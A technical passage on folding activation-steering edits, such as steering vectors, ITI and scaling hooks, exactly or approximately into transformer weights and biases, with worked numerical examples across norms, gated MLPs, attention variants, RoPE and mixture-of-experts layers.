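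W(g ⊙ n + b) + c = (W diag(s)) [(g ⊙ n + b − z) / s] + (c + Wz),

where n is the vector before the gain and the division by s is coordinate by coordinate. The bracket is a LayerNorm output with gain g/s and bias (b − z)/s.

Suppose the norm's output is (60, 0.5), W is the single row (1, 2) and c is zero, so the result is 61. With z = (50, 0) and s = (10, 1), the bracket becomes (1, 0.5), which is much easier to round. The new row (10, 2) gives 11, and adding the new bias of 50 gives 61 again. All matrices that take the same norm's output as input must use the same s and z.

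*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) instead uses rotations, which spread a few large coordinates over all the others. It folds the normalization gains into the weights that follow, then folds the rotation of the residual stream into the weights. Some further rotations inside the layers still run as extra operations.

These methods change the norm's output and then undo the change in the next matrix, so the model computes the same function as before, apart from rounding error. An activation edit makes only the first change, because it is meant to alter the model's behaviour.

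TransformerLens, a library for studying a model's internal computation, folds norms to simplify analysis. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), version 2.16.1 by default moves each LayerNorm's gain and bias into the next layer and centres the write matrices. Version 3.0.0, released in April 2026, added a way of loading models that keeps the original weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode.

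An edit found in the folded model may need to be converted before it is folded into the original checkpoint. In the folded model, the norm's output is n and the next matrix is W diag(g), so adding v to n contributes W(g ⊙ v). The matching vector after the original norm is therefore g ⊙ v. With g = (2, 1), a steering vector of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). A vector s that scales n should multiply only the gain of the original LayerNorm, because the folded model applies the LayerNorm's bias in the next layer, after the hook.

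## Can an edit be moved through an activation function, attention or expert routing?

Every exact fold so far changes the matrix, bias or gain closest to the hook. That can be inconvenient, for example when the closest matrix has no bias or is shared by several attention heads. We could then try to put the change on the other side of an activation function, an attention step or a router. This is exact only if an edit before the operation has the same effect, for every input, as some fixed edit after it.

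### Activation functions

The MLPs in GPT-2 have no gate. They compute

W_D σ(W_U p + b_U) + b_D.

Adding v to b_U shifts the input of σ by v, and adding W_D t to b_D has the same effect as shifting the output of σ by t.

A constant added before the activation function σ can't be replaced by a constant added after it, or vice versa. Suppose σ is ReLU and its input is −3 at one token and 1 at another. Adding 2 to the input changes the outputs from 0 and 1 to 0 and 3. No single constant added after ReLU can do this, because the first output stays the same and the second rises by 2. Subtracting 1 from the original outputs gives −1 and 0, which no bias before ReLU can produce because ReLU's output is never negative.

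A positive scale passes through ReLU because ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) whenever c is positive. Doubling a hidden unit after ReLU is therefore the same as doubling its row of W_U and its entry of b_U. A negative scale doesn't pass through, because ReLU(−1 · 2) is 0 but −1 · ReLU(2) is −2. Most matrices that mix coordinates don't pass through either. For example, if the input is (1, −1) and the edit replaces the first coordinate with the sum of both, the first coordinate ends up as 0 if the edit comes before ReLU and 1 if it comes after.

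Fewer scaling edits can be moved through smooth activation functions. SiLU(2) is 1.762, while 2 × SiLU(1) is only 1.462. For GELU, the function in GPT-2, the values are 1.95 and 1.68. Only scales of 0 and 1 pass through either function for every input, and 0 works because both functions map 0 to 0. We can therefore turn a hidden unit off by setting its row of W_U and its bias to zero, but to double its output we have to change the matching column of W_D.

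### Gated MLPs

We folded the (IA)³ scaling of the hidden vector, a = σ(W_G p) ⊙ (W_U p), into the columns of W_D. It also fits into the rows of W_U, because that branch has no activation function:

s ⊙ a = σ(W_G p) ⊙ (diag(s) W_U p).

Scaling a hidden unit can be folded into W_U but not into W_G. Suppose that for one hidden unit W_G p is 1 and W_U p is 3, so the unit's value is SiLU(1) · 3 = 2.19. A hook that doubles this value gives 4.39, and so does doubling the unit's row of W_U. Doubling its row of W_G instead gives SiLU(2) · 3 = 5.28.

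The table lists the exact folds for each point inside the gated MLP. A fold that scales the rows of a matrix must also scale the matrix's bias, if it has one.

| Site of the hook | Adding v | Multiplying by s |
|---|---|---|
| W_G p, before σ | Bias v on W_G | Rows of W_G |
| σ(W_G p) | None into the existing matrices | Rows of W_U or columns of W_D |
| W_U p | Bias v on W_U | Rows of W_U or columns of W_D |
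| Hidden vector a | Bias W_D v on W_D | Rows of W_U or columns of W_D |

The one exception is adding a vector v to σ(W_G p), because this activation is multiplied elementwise by W_U p. The edit therefore adds v ⊙ (W_U p) to the hidden vector. This term varies by token, so a bias can't supply it, and rescaling W_U or W_D would multiply the original hidden vector rather than add the term.

Some gated MLPs don't follow this table. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the models' gated activation as unconventional, with clamping and a residual connection. Hugging Face's *modeling gpt oss* code clamps the W_U branch to between −7 and 7, adds 1 to it, and multiplies the result by the other branch.

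Suppose a hook doubles a hidden unit in gpt-oss whose W_U branch has the value 3. The branch contributes a factor of 3 + 1 = 4, which should rise to 8. Doubling the branch's row of W_U and its bias gives 6 + 1 = 7, and raising the bias by a further 1 corrects this to 7 + 1 = 8. But if the branch has the value 4, the factor should rise from 5 to 10. The corrected fold computes 9, which the clamp cuts to 7, so the factor is only 8. A scaling of the hidden units in gpt-oss should therefore be folded into the columns of W_D, which come after the clamp.

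### Constants in values, keys and queries

Let q be the current token's query, and let k_j and v_j be the key and value of token j. The softmax turns the scores q · k_j into the attention weights α_j, which add up to one. (Models also divide the scores by a constant, which doesn't affect the argument.)

If a hook adds the same constant c to every value, the head's weighted average becomes

Σ_j α_j (v_j + c) = Σ_j α_j v_j + c.

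The constant comes out unchanged, whatever the weights are. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, values of 4 and 0 average to 3, and values of 6 and 2 average to 5. So a bias on W_V has the same effect as a constant added to the head's output, and we can move it through W_O into the output bias. TransformerLens offers this as a standard step. The documentation of TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* states the premise that attention weights add up to one, and gives the new bias as

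b_O + Σ_h W_Oʰ b_Vʰ,

where b_Vʰ is the value bias of head h. This is the formula for folding ITI, with the value bias in place of the steering vector for each head.

The identity also works in reverse, so a constant added to a head's output can instead be added to the value bias, provided that all heads sharing that value matrix need the same constant. This is useful for Qwen2.5 models, which have biases on W_V but none on W_O. The value biases in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B have 512 entries, while the residual stream has 3,584 coordinates, so this method can only produce steering vectors in a subspace of at most 512 dimensions.

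Adding c to every key has no effect in this kind of attention. Each score changes from q · k_j to q · k_j + q · c, and the extra term is the same for every j, so the softmax cancels it. Adding c to the query changes each score by c · k_j, which differs between tokens. For example, suppose q is 1 and the two keys are 2 and 1. The scores are then 2 and 1, and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 5 to both keys changes the scores to 7 and 6 but doesn't change the weights. Adding 1 to the query changes the scores to 4 and 2 and the weights to 0.88 and 0.12.

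*Multi-Head Attention* (2020) pointed out that the key bias can be disabled without consequence, and that the query bias produces a score based only on the content of the keys. In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) derived the roles of the key, query and value biases and tested them on the RoBERTa and BART families of language models. They replaced every key bias with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5, and ran 100 Wikipedia sentences through the models. No entry of the final activations changed by more than about 0.0001, which they attribute to rounding. The same replacements in the query or value biases changed some entries by on the order of 1 to 100.

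They also measured RoBERTa-large's accuracy on three classification tasks, and random key biases left all three scores unchanged. On a sentiment task, random query biases lowered accuracy from 96% to 70%, and random value biases lowered it to 49%, about the level of guessing.

For the same reason, training a constant for the keys of such a model is pointless. Namazifar and colleagues tested this with BitFit, a method that fine-tunes only a model's biases. Leaving out the key biases cut the trained parameters in BART-large by 11%, with no significant difference in the quality of its summaries.

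### Rotary position encoding

RoBERTa, BART and GPT-2 add position information to the embeddings. LLaMA, Qwen and gpt-oss instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which changes the result for keys. It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Write R_t for the rotation at position t. The score for a query at position t and a key at position j is then

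(R_t q_t) · (R_j k_j) = q_tᵀ R_{j−t} k_j,

which depends on the distance between the tokens, but not on where the two of them are in the text.

Adding a constant c to every key before the rotation adds q_tᵀ R_{j−t} c to each score. This term varies with j, so the softmax no longer cancels it. For a single pair that rotates by one radian per position, with q = (1, 0) and c = (1, 0), the term is the cosine of the distance, which is 1 for the current token, 0.54 for the token before it, −0.42 two places back and −0.99 three places back. If the original scores were all equal, the current token gets about 7.3 times as much weight as the one three places back.

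The extra term depends on the query and the distance, but not on which token is at position j. *SVD-Attention* (2026) draws the same distinction for a term it drops to compress attention. The softmax cancels that term exactly without RoPE, but with RoPE the term becomes a bias that varies with distance.

Some models rotate only part of each query and key. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the other coordinates contribute to the attention score regardless of position. A constant added to the unrotated coordinates of every key therefore still cancels in the softmax, unless the model normalizes the keys after the hook.

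The position of the hook relative to the rotation determines whether there is a fold:

| Constant c added to | Extra term in the score | Exact fold |
|---|---|---|
| Keys before rotation | q_tᵀ R_{j−t} c | Bias c on W_K |
| Keys after rotation | (R_t q_t) · c, equal for all j | Remove the hook, since the softmax cancels the term |
| Queries before rotation | cᵀ R_{j−t} k_j | Bias c on W_Q |
| Queries after rotation | c · (R_j k_j) | None in general |

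In the last row, a bias on W_Q would have to undo the rotation at position t, so the bias would have to be different at every position.

#### Scaling rotated keys

A scaling vector can be moved through the rotation if its two factors for each pair are equal. Rotating (1, 0) by 90 degrees gives (0, 1). If we scale by (2, 1) before rotating, we get (0, 2), but if we scale afterwards, we get (0, 1). With factors of (2, 2), both orders give (0, 2). A hook that scales the keys after the rotation therefore folds into the rows of W_K only if it scales both members of each pair by the same factor. More generally, a matrix applied to a pair can be moved through the rotation if it is a rotation multiplied by a number.

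We have to know which coordinates form a pair. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) notes that the original proposal paired adjacent coordinates, while models such as Llama and Qwen2 pair each coordinate in the first half of a head with its counterpart in the second half, so in a head with 128 coordinates, the first is paired with the 65th. A scaling vector with equal factors for coordinates 1 and 2 would pass through the rotation in the original layout but not in Llama's.

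Without RoPE, we can also move any scaling from the keys to the queries, because

q · (s ⊙ k) = (s ⊙ q) · k.

Scaling the key elementwise by s gives the same attention score as scaling the query by s. With q = (1, 2), k = (3, 1) and s = (2, 0.5), scaling the key gives (1, 2) · (6, 0.5) = 7, and scaling the query gives (2, 1) · (3, 1) = 7. The fold can therefore multiply the rows of W_Q and the entries of its bias by s instead of those of W_K. RoPE applies a rotation between q and k, so moving the scaling from one to the other works if the two factors within each rotated pair of dimensions are equal.

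The move is most useful for grouped-query attention, because the heads in a group share their keys as well as their values. Suppose a hook multiplies all the scores of a single head by 2, which makes that head concentrate more on its highest-scoring tokens. Doubling the shared keys would affect every head in the group, but doubling the rows of W_Q for that head affects it alone. In the other direction, a scaling of the queries can move to the shared keys only if every head in the group has the same factors. (If the model normalizes its queries and keys, the factors belong in the gains after those norms, as far as the gains have room for them.)

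### Attention sinks and output gates

The results for constants in the values and keys depend on the attention weights adding up to one. In gpt-oss they don't. OpenAI gives each attention head a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax, so that a head can pay no attention to any token. With scores z_j and a learned number β for the head, the weights are

α_j = e^(z_j) / (e^β + Σ_i e^(z_i)).

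Hugging Face's code adds β, often called an attention sink, to the list of scores as if it belonged to an extra token, computes the softmax, and drops the extra token's weight. The remaining weights sum to S, which is below one and varies across tokens and heads.

A constant c added to the values now adds Sc to the attention output. Suppose β is 0 and there are two tokens. If both have a score of 0, S is 2/3 and a constant of 3 adds 2 to the output. If both have a score of 2, S is 0.94 and the same constant adds 2.81. Because S depends on the scores, moving the value bias of gpt-oss into its output bias would change the model.

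Hooks on the values still fold into the bias on W_V. ITI still folds into the bias on W_O because its hook acts after attention averages the values. These two edits are different in gpt-oss but can be the same in LLaMA. gpt-oss already has both biases, so neither fold needs a new parameter.

The sink also matters for constants added to the keys after the rotation. These constants shift all the scores by the same amount but leave β unchanged. In the example, raising both scores from 0 to 2 keeps the two tokens' weights equal but increases the sum of those weights from 0.67 to 0.94, so removing the hook would no longer be exact.

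#### Gates on the attention output

Recent Qwen models break the argument at a later step. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention. The best results came from multiplying the averaged values m by a gate just before W_O:

m′ = m ⊙ sigmoid(W_θ u),

where u is the normalized stream vector, W_θ is a trained matrix, and the sigmoid returns numbers between 0 and 1. The weights still add up to one, so a constant c in the values reaches m unchanged. But the gate then multiplies it by a different factor at each token. With gate values of 0.1 and 0.9, a constant of 3 becomes 0.3 and 2.7, and no output bias can match both.

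Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gate's benefit to making the combination of W_V and W_O nonlinear. Without the gate, these are consecutive linear maps that could be merged into one. The gate also reduced the average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

The gate doesn't rule out folding, but it makes the exact site of the hook important:

- A constant added to m after the gate folds into a bias on W_O, as with ITI.
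- A constant added to m before the gate folds into a bias on W_V, if all heads that share a value matrix have the same constant.
- A scaling of m folds into the columns of W_O on either side of the gate, because multiplications can be done in any order.

Keras' *Qwen3_5MoeBackbone model* documentation confirms that the full-attention layers of Qwen3.5's mixture-of-experts models have sigmoid output gates. (Alibaba has since released weights for a newer generation, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).) The default configuration in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* has no attention biases, so folding in a constant requires adding a bias. The configuration also has 16 query heads but only two value heads, so a bias on W_V gives the same constant to all eight query heads that share a value head.

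Most layers in this family don't use softmax attention. In Qwen3-Next, an earlier model with the same gate, runs of three Gated DeltaNet layers alternate with single attention layers, as Raschka describes in *gated attention*. Gated DeltaNet updates a running memory instead of averaging values with weights that add up to one, so the arguments about constants in values and keys don't apply to it. A vector added to the stream after such a layer can still become a bias on the layer's output matrix.

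### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many large models replace the MLP with a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains smaller MLPs called experts. For each token, a small matrix called the router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores contribute. The layer multiplies the output of each selected expert e by a routing weight r_e and adds up the results.

If a hook adds v to the stream after this layer, we can try putting a bias of v on the W_D of every expert. The layer then computes

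Σ_e r_e (W_Dᵉ a_e + v) = Σ_e r_e W_Dᵉ a_e + (Σ_e r_e) v,

where a_e is the hidden vector of expert e. The fold is exact if the routing weights of the selected experts add up to one at every token. If they always add up to some other constant C, a bias of v/C is exact.

In gpt-oss, the routing weights add up to one because the router selects four experts for each token and computes the softmax over only their scores. Hugging Face's code also gives each expert an output bias and adds it before multiplying by the routing weight. So the fold is exact and needs no new parameters, but it has to change the biases of all 128 experts in a layer of the larger model, since the router could select any of them.

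A router can instead compute the softmax over all the experts and keep the weights of the selected ones without rescaling them. Suppose two selected experts have weights of 0.5 and 0.2 at one token and 0.3 and 0.1 at another. The bias then adds 0.7v at the first token and 0.4v at the second. To add exactly v at every token, the bias has to be somewhere that the routing weights don't scale it.

Some designs run a shared expert for every token alongside the selected ones. If the layer adds the shared expert's output with a fixed weight of one, a bias of v on that expert's W_D reproduces the edit exactly. This doesn't work in Qwen3.5, where the shared expert has a sigmoid gate, according to Keras. With gate values of 0.2 and 0.8 at two tokens, the bias would add 0.2v and 0.8v. A separate bias added after the layer has combined all the experts works for any routing weights and any gate, but it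 is a new parameter.

Multiplying the layer's output by a matrix A is easier, because the routing weights don't have to add up to one:

A Σ_e r_e W_Dᵉ a_e = Σ_e r_e (A W_Dᵉ) a_e.

We replace W_D with AW_D in every expert, including any shared one, and multiply their output biases by A. This handles scaling vectors and projection edits applied to the layer's output before it is added to the residual stream.

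An edit to the layer's input must also be folded into the router. If a hook adds v to the normalized vector p, the forward fold needs the usual two biases in every expert, plus a bias of W_R v on the router matrix W_R. Without the router's bias, the folded model could select different experts. Suppose a router selects the higher-scoring of two experts, their scores are 1.0 and 0.9, and W_R v is (0, 0.2). The hook raises the second score to 1.1, so the second expert runs. If the fold changed only the experts, the scores would stay at 1.0 and 0.9, and the first expert would run.

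## What changes when an edit must apply to every token?

A bias takes effect every time its layer runs, so a folded edit acts on the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's text, the markers between chat turns, the first token, and everything the model writes. Many published steering methods edit fewer tokens. Folding a vector from one of these methods therefore changes the intervention, even if the site stays the same.

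### How an edited token affects later ones

A language model usually processes the whole prompt in one pass and then generates one token per pass. Each attention layer stores every token's keys and values in a cache, where later tokens can read them. If a hook adds v to the stream of a prompt token after block 10, the keys and values that later blocks store for that token also change, and they stay changed for the rest of the response. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) notes that in its prompt-only setting, the edit stops when generation starts, but the cached states can still affect what the model writes.

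To estimate the effect on one attention head in the next block, leave out the normalization and assume that the attention weights α_j don't change. Each edited token's value changes by W_V v, so the head's output changes by

(Σ_{j∈S} α_j) W_V v,

where S is the set of edited tokens. For example, suppose a newly generated token gives weights of 0.5 and 0.3 to two prompt tokens and 0.2 to itself. Editing only generated tokens changes the head's output by 0.2 W_V v, editing only the prompt changes it by 0.8 W_V v, and editing all tokens changes it by W_V v. As the response gets longer and draws more of the attention, the effect of editing only generated tokens grows. An edit of all tokens has its full effect from the start.

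It is reasonable to assume that attention weights stay fixed for at least one kind of steering. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traced how vectors that control refusal act inside three models and found that almost none of the most important connections led into queries or keys. The vectors affected attention mainly through the values.

When an edit applies only to generated tokens, its effect on later turns of a chat can also depend on whether the software keeps the cache. If it does, the model's earlier replies stay edited. If it rebuilds the cache from the text, those replies are now part of the prompt and lose the edit. A folded edit applies to every token, so it gives the same result either way.

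Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, measured how much the choice of tokens matters. They built steering vectors from average differences between activations and increased the strength until most outputs became corrupted or incoherent. These are the strengths at which that happened:

| Edited tokens | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama2-7B-Chat |
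|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |

A strength of 20 is well below the breaking point of both models when the edit applies only to generated tokens, but the same vector folded into a bias would be almost seven times too strong. These values are rough, and Gao and colleagues limited responses to 32 tokens, so edits to generated tokens had little time to build up. Even so, the gap between 3 and 50 is too large to ignore when folding.

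*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) adds vectors to the cached keys and values at one chosen position, once, after the model has processed the prompt. The stated reason for editing only once is that repeated activation edits can compound across layers and generation steps until the model is oversteered. A bias keeps applying after the prompt, so its strength has to be low enough to avoid oversteering throughout the text.

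### ITI as a hook and as a bias

Li and colleagues describe ITI as an edit repeated for each token the model generates. Their diagram shows the edit at the last token only, but the bias they offer as a permanent version of it acts on all tokens.

A hook that edits only the last position in each pass edits the last prompt token and then each generated token, since each generated token is the last position in its own pass. The cache keeps the results. The bias makes all these edits and also edits every earlier prompt token. When the prompt is long and the answer is short, the hook therefore misses most of the tokens that the bias edits.

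The same hook has a different effect if the cache is off. The model then reprocesses the whole text for each new token, and the hook edits only the newest token. The model recomputes the tokens edited in earlier passes without the edit. So a hook on the last position can be two different interventions depending on whether the cache is on, although the cache normally affects only speed, and neither intervention is equivalent to the bias. A hook that edits every position in every pass is equivalent to the bias, with or without the cache.

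The original repository, *Honest LLaMA*, has separate scripts for testing the hook and the folded model. The Hugging Face cards for *honest_llama_7B* and *honest llama2 chat 7B* do not compare the hooked and folded versions, and no one appears to have measured the difference.

The effect of editing the rest of the prompt would be easy to measure. We could score one model on TruthfulQA with the hook at the last position and again with the hook at every position, then take the difference. We could also score the model with the folded bias, which should match the hook at every position apart from rounding.

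### The first token

In many models, the first token draws a large share of the attention regardless of the text. That share averaged 46.7% in the ungated model that Qiu and colleagues studied. The first token's stream vector also often has massive activations, which are a few coordinates far larger than the rest.

RMSNorm weakens a steering vector at such a token. Suppose the stream has 4,096 coordinates, all equal to 1 except one that is 1,000. The root mean square is then about 15.7, compared with 1 for a token whose coordinates are all 1, so a small v moves the normalized vector only about one sixteenth as far.

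If every token has a root mean square of 1, editing all of them changes the head's output by W_V v. If the first token instead has a root mean square of 15.7 and receives 46.7% of the attention, the change is only 0.533 + 0.467/15.7 ≈ 0.56 times as large. Leaving the first token unedited would lower this factor only to 0.53. Editing that token should therefore make little difference if the edit comes after the massive activations have formed and doesn't change the attention weights.

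An edit in an earlier layer could matter more. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) studied a Llama-based speech recognizer in which some tokens in the middle of a sequence also drew unusual amounts of attention. Their stream vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector of the beginning-of-sequence marker, a special token that many models put before the text. Rotating two of these vectors away from the marker's removed both the extra attention and the massive activations, and rotating an ordinary token's vector towards the marker's produced both. Adding a steering vector at every token could, in principle, cause either change by accident.

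These edits, though, rotated selected tokens rather than adding a steering vector. There appears to be no direct comparison of steering with and without the first token, so there is little evidence for a general rule about excluding it.

An edit that skips the beginning-of-sequence marker can still affect massive activations at other tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) compared models with and without the marker and found that adding it moved some of Mixtral-8x7B's massive activations onto the marker, but didn't change where in the sequence they occurred in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

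A bias on W_O or W_D can't skip the first token. But if the hook adds v before the first block, we can fold v into the embedding and leave the row for the start-of-text marker unchanged. We can also leave out the markers between chat turns this way. In GPT-2, we can instead add v to every position vector except the first. These folds are exact, but they can't separate the prompt from the response, because a token has the same embedding row in both.

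### Is it better to steer fewer tokens?

Recent experiments suggest that steering every token often reduces a model's general ability more than necessary. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors that act on only a few prompt tokens and compared them with vectors that act on the whole prompt and response, the kind a bias can reproduce. They used AxBench, which tests whether a model can work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers while still following the instruction.

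The prompt-only vectors did better on AxBench when Bao and colleagues trained each vector's strength together with its direction. They also gave a better balance between general ability and resistance to attacks that try to suppress the concept. Bao and colleagues say these vectors work mainly by changing the cache, and that full-sequence steering does damage because it interferes too much with generation. Joint training also works for full-sequence vectors, so someone who needs a foldable vector can still use it to avoid choosing a strength afterwards.

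In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested an even shorter intervention, Prefix Steering, which starts at the last prompt token and stops after a fixed number of tokens, sometimes just one. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, and giving the final answer to a mathematics problem in one of two formats. They measured general ability by accuracy on multiple-choice questions or on the mathematics problems.

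Steering only the first one or five tokens of a response often kept much of the control that continued steering achieved, and usually preserved more of the model's general ability. An edit at the start of a response could still influence the format of the final answer after the model had worked through the problem. Zhu and Zhu say they can't tell from their experiments whether the changed cache or the text generated under its influence carries the effect forward.

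Two details limit how far this applies to folding. Zhu and Zhu's "full steering" also starts at the last prompt token, so they never tested the equivalent of a bias, which would edit the whole prompt. They also chose each additive strength from 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the activations. The best strength for continued steering could easily lie between two of these values, in which case their results would understate how well it works.

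*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) suggests another reason why applying one strength to all tokens, as a bias does, may be a poor choice. It treats a prompt as a kind of activation steering that affects each token differently, and imitates that effect with a separate strength at each position.

### When does a prefix edit match a shift of every token?

Most of Zhu and Zhu's theorems and lemmas compare steering with prompting, and only one compares steering at different numbers of tokens.

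Their Theorem 1 shows that, for one attention head and one query, adding some vector r to the last prompt token gives the same output as adding one more token to the prompt, provided that some direction changes the last token's attention score without changing its value. Suppose the last token has a weight of 2 and a value of 4 (before the weights are scaled to add up to one), and the extra token has a weight of 1 and a value of 1. An edited token with a weight of 3 and a value of 3 makes the same contribution as the two tokens together, since 2·4 + 1·1 = 3·3. The theorem doesn't show that this edit is equivalent to adding r at every token.

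Lemma 5 is closer to the question of folding. It compares adding λr to a set S of tokens with adding βr to just one of them, token j. If the attention weights don't change, the two edits give the same head output when

β = λ (Σ_{i∈S} α_i) / α_j.

The attention weights stay unchanged if W_K r is perpendicular to the query. Otherwise, the lemma bounds the error by a term that grows with the size of their dot product. If S contains every token that the head can read, the attention weights over S sum to one and β = λ/α_j. If token j receives 5% of the attention, β is therefore 20 times λ.

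The two edits can agree at one head's output without making the whole models equivalent. Another head might give token j 20% of its attention and need only 5 times the strength, so no single β works for both heads, and the attention weights change with each generated token. The lemma also assumes that the current token's own vector stays fixed, but shifting every token changes that vector, and the skip connection carries the change onwards. A prefix edit is not applied to the current token once the prefix has ended.

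Zhu and Zhu compared editing one token with editing 128 tokens on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B. Of the strengths they tried, the one the lemma predicts gave the smallest average difference in attention output. They warn that this strength needn't be the best for controlling behaviour, because an edit that matches full steering may also reproduce its damage.

### Fitting a vector for folding

A vector meant for folding should be fitted and evaluated at every position. A hook at every token gives the same outputs as the folded model, so the model doesn't need to be built first. The strength should also be chosen with this hook, since a value that works when applied only to generated tokens may be far too high when applied to every token.

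The direction may need refitting too. Both Gao et al. and Zhu and Zhu compute their vectors from activations at the last prompt token, and these vectors may not suit tokens in the middle of a user's document. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) goes a little further by averaging over several of the last tokens. A more direct solution is to train the edit in the form the folded model will use, as Sinii et al. did with one vector per block. *LoFiT* (2024) does the same for attention heads, training their offsets as biases.

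The evaluation should include long system prompts, multi-turn chats and documents pasted in by the user, as well as short questions. The bias edits the activations at every token of these texts, and a test on short questions alone could miss the damage.

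## How close is the match when exact folding is impossible?

When an edit can't be folded exactly, a bias or a changed weight matrix may still approximate it. To measure how closely, let d be the edited activation minus the original at the edit's site. Since d usually varies from token to token, we record it over a large sample of text and write d̄ for its mean.

### The best constant

A bias adds the same vector c at every token, so its error is d − c, which we can split into (d − d̄) + (d̄ − c). Squaring the length and averaging over tokens gives

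mean |d − c|² = mean |d − d̄|² + |d̄ − c|².

The cross term is zero because d − d̄ averages to zero. Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c = d̄. So the constant that minimizes the mean squared error is the mean effect, and the remaining error is the effect's variance.

In an earlier example, a hook that added (1, 0) just before an RMSNorm could not be folded forward exactly. After the norm, its effect was (0.152, −0.131) at one token and (0.018, −0.014) at the other. The best constant is their mean, (0.085, −0.072), which leaves about 39% of the effect's mean squared length as error. The two effects point in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.998), so nearly all of this error comes from their different lengths.

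If the effect always lies along one direction and only its strength t varies, the best constant leaves a fraction var(t)/mean(t²) of the mean squared effect unmatched. That fraction is 20% if t is equally often 1 and 3, and 100% if t is equally often 1 and −1, because the best constant is then zero.

A few unusual tokens can also pull the mean away from the effect at the other tokens. If the effect is 1 at 99 tokens and 101 at the first token, the best constant is 2, twice the effect at the other 99. The large error at the first token may matter less than its size suggests. Adila and colleagues prove that if two stream vectors are a distance ε apart, their LayerNorm outputs (without the gain) differ by at most ε divided by the smaller of the two vectors' standard deviations. We can account for this by giving less weight to tokens with long stream vectors, which makes the best constant the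 weighted mean.

In 2019, Nagel and colleagues proposed a correction for quantization based on the same idea, which they called bias correction. Suppose a weight of 1.3 rounds to 1 and the inputs are 8 and 12. Rounding lowers the outputs by 2.4 and 3.6. Adding the average drop, 3, to the bias leaves errors of 0.6 and −0.6.

### The best linear replacement

A layer can also change its weights, which lets the replacement vary with the layer's input z. We then look for the matrix M and constant c that minimize

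mean |d − Mz − c|².

For any given M, the argument above gives c = d̄ − Mm, where m is the mean of z. Substituting this leaves mean |(d − d̄) − M(z − m)|². Setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives

M = C_dz C_zz⁻¹,

where C_dz is the mean of (d − d̄)(z − m)ᵀ and C_zz is the mean of (z − m)(z − m)ᵀ, which we assume is invertible. This is the linear regression of d on z. To fold it backward, we add M to the layer's weights and c to its bias.

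For example, no affine layer can exactly reproduce an edit that sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose the layer's output h is −2, 0 or 2 equally often. The edit then adds 2, 0 and 0, respectively. The best constant to add is 2/3, which gives a mean squared error of 8/9. Regressing the edit's additions on h gives 2/3 − h/2, which adds 5/3, 2/3 and −1/3 and lowers the error to 2/9. The fold halves the layer's weights and bias, then adds 2/3 to the bias.

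The same method gives the best available fold for a matrix A that multiplies the residual stream. Replacing W with AW leaves out (A − I)x, so we regress this missing term on F(x), the vector that enters W. Suppose the stream has one coordinate, A = 2, and x is 1 at one token and 2 at another. Normalization removes the difference, so F(x) is the same at both tokens, say 1. The missing term is 1 at the first token and 2 at the second, but a weight change must add the same amount at both. The least-squares choice is to add 1.5, which leaves 10% of the missing term's mean square.

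How much the regression recovers in a real model depends on how well F(x) predicts x. Adila and colleagues derive a similar regression for the reverse problem, using an edit of the whole stream to reproduce a linear edit of the MLP's output. The error is small if the MLP's output and the stream vary from token to token in similar ways. They also found that the MLP's output had only 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the whole block's output in a Llama 3.2 model, so the part that doesn't come from the MLP is too large to ignore.

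A bias fitted jointly with a weight change differs from the best bias on its own. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) replaces the effect of worked examples in a prompt with a permanent change at the attention output. One version uses only a bias, equal to the mean output difference, and the other uses both a weight change and a bias. The two biases had an average cosine similarity of only 0.636. In a least-squares fit, they differ by Mm, the part of the mean effect that the weight change M already supplies. If M is dropped after a joint fit, c therefore needs to be recomputed as the mean output difference.

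### Imitating a bias with a weight matrix

If a model has no bias at the site, a change of weights can imitate one. To add approximately v, we can change the layer's matrix by

ΔW = v mᵀ / |m|².

At a token with input z, this adds v multiplied by (m · z)/|m|². The factor is one when z = m, and it averages to one over the sample. The mean squared error is

|v|² (mᵀ C_zz m) / |m|⁴,

which is |v|² times the squared ratio of the inputs' standard deviation along m to the length of m. So the imitation is good when the mean input is long compared with the spread of the inputs along it. If m is close to zero, small differences between inputs produce large errors.

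Let v = (0.5, −1), and suppose the inputs are (1, 1) and (3, −1), so their mean is m = (2, 0). Then ΔW has rows (0.25, 0) and (−0.5, 0). It adds 0.5v at the first token and 1.5v at the second, instead of v at both, so the squared error at each token is 25% of |v|².

A regression without a bias can do better. The best matrix for a constant target is v mᵀ S⁻¹, where S is the mean of zzᵀ. In the example, this matrix has rows (0.25, 0.25) and (−0.5, −0.5), and it adds exactly v at both tokens. This works because the input's two coordinates always add up to 2, so their sum can serve as the constant coordinate that a bias needs. Real inputs rarely contain an exact constant, but the regression gives more weight to combinations of coordinates that vary little compared with their mean.

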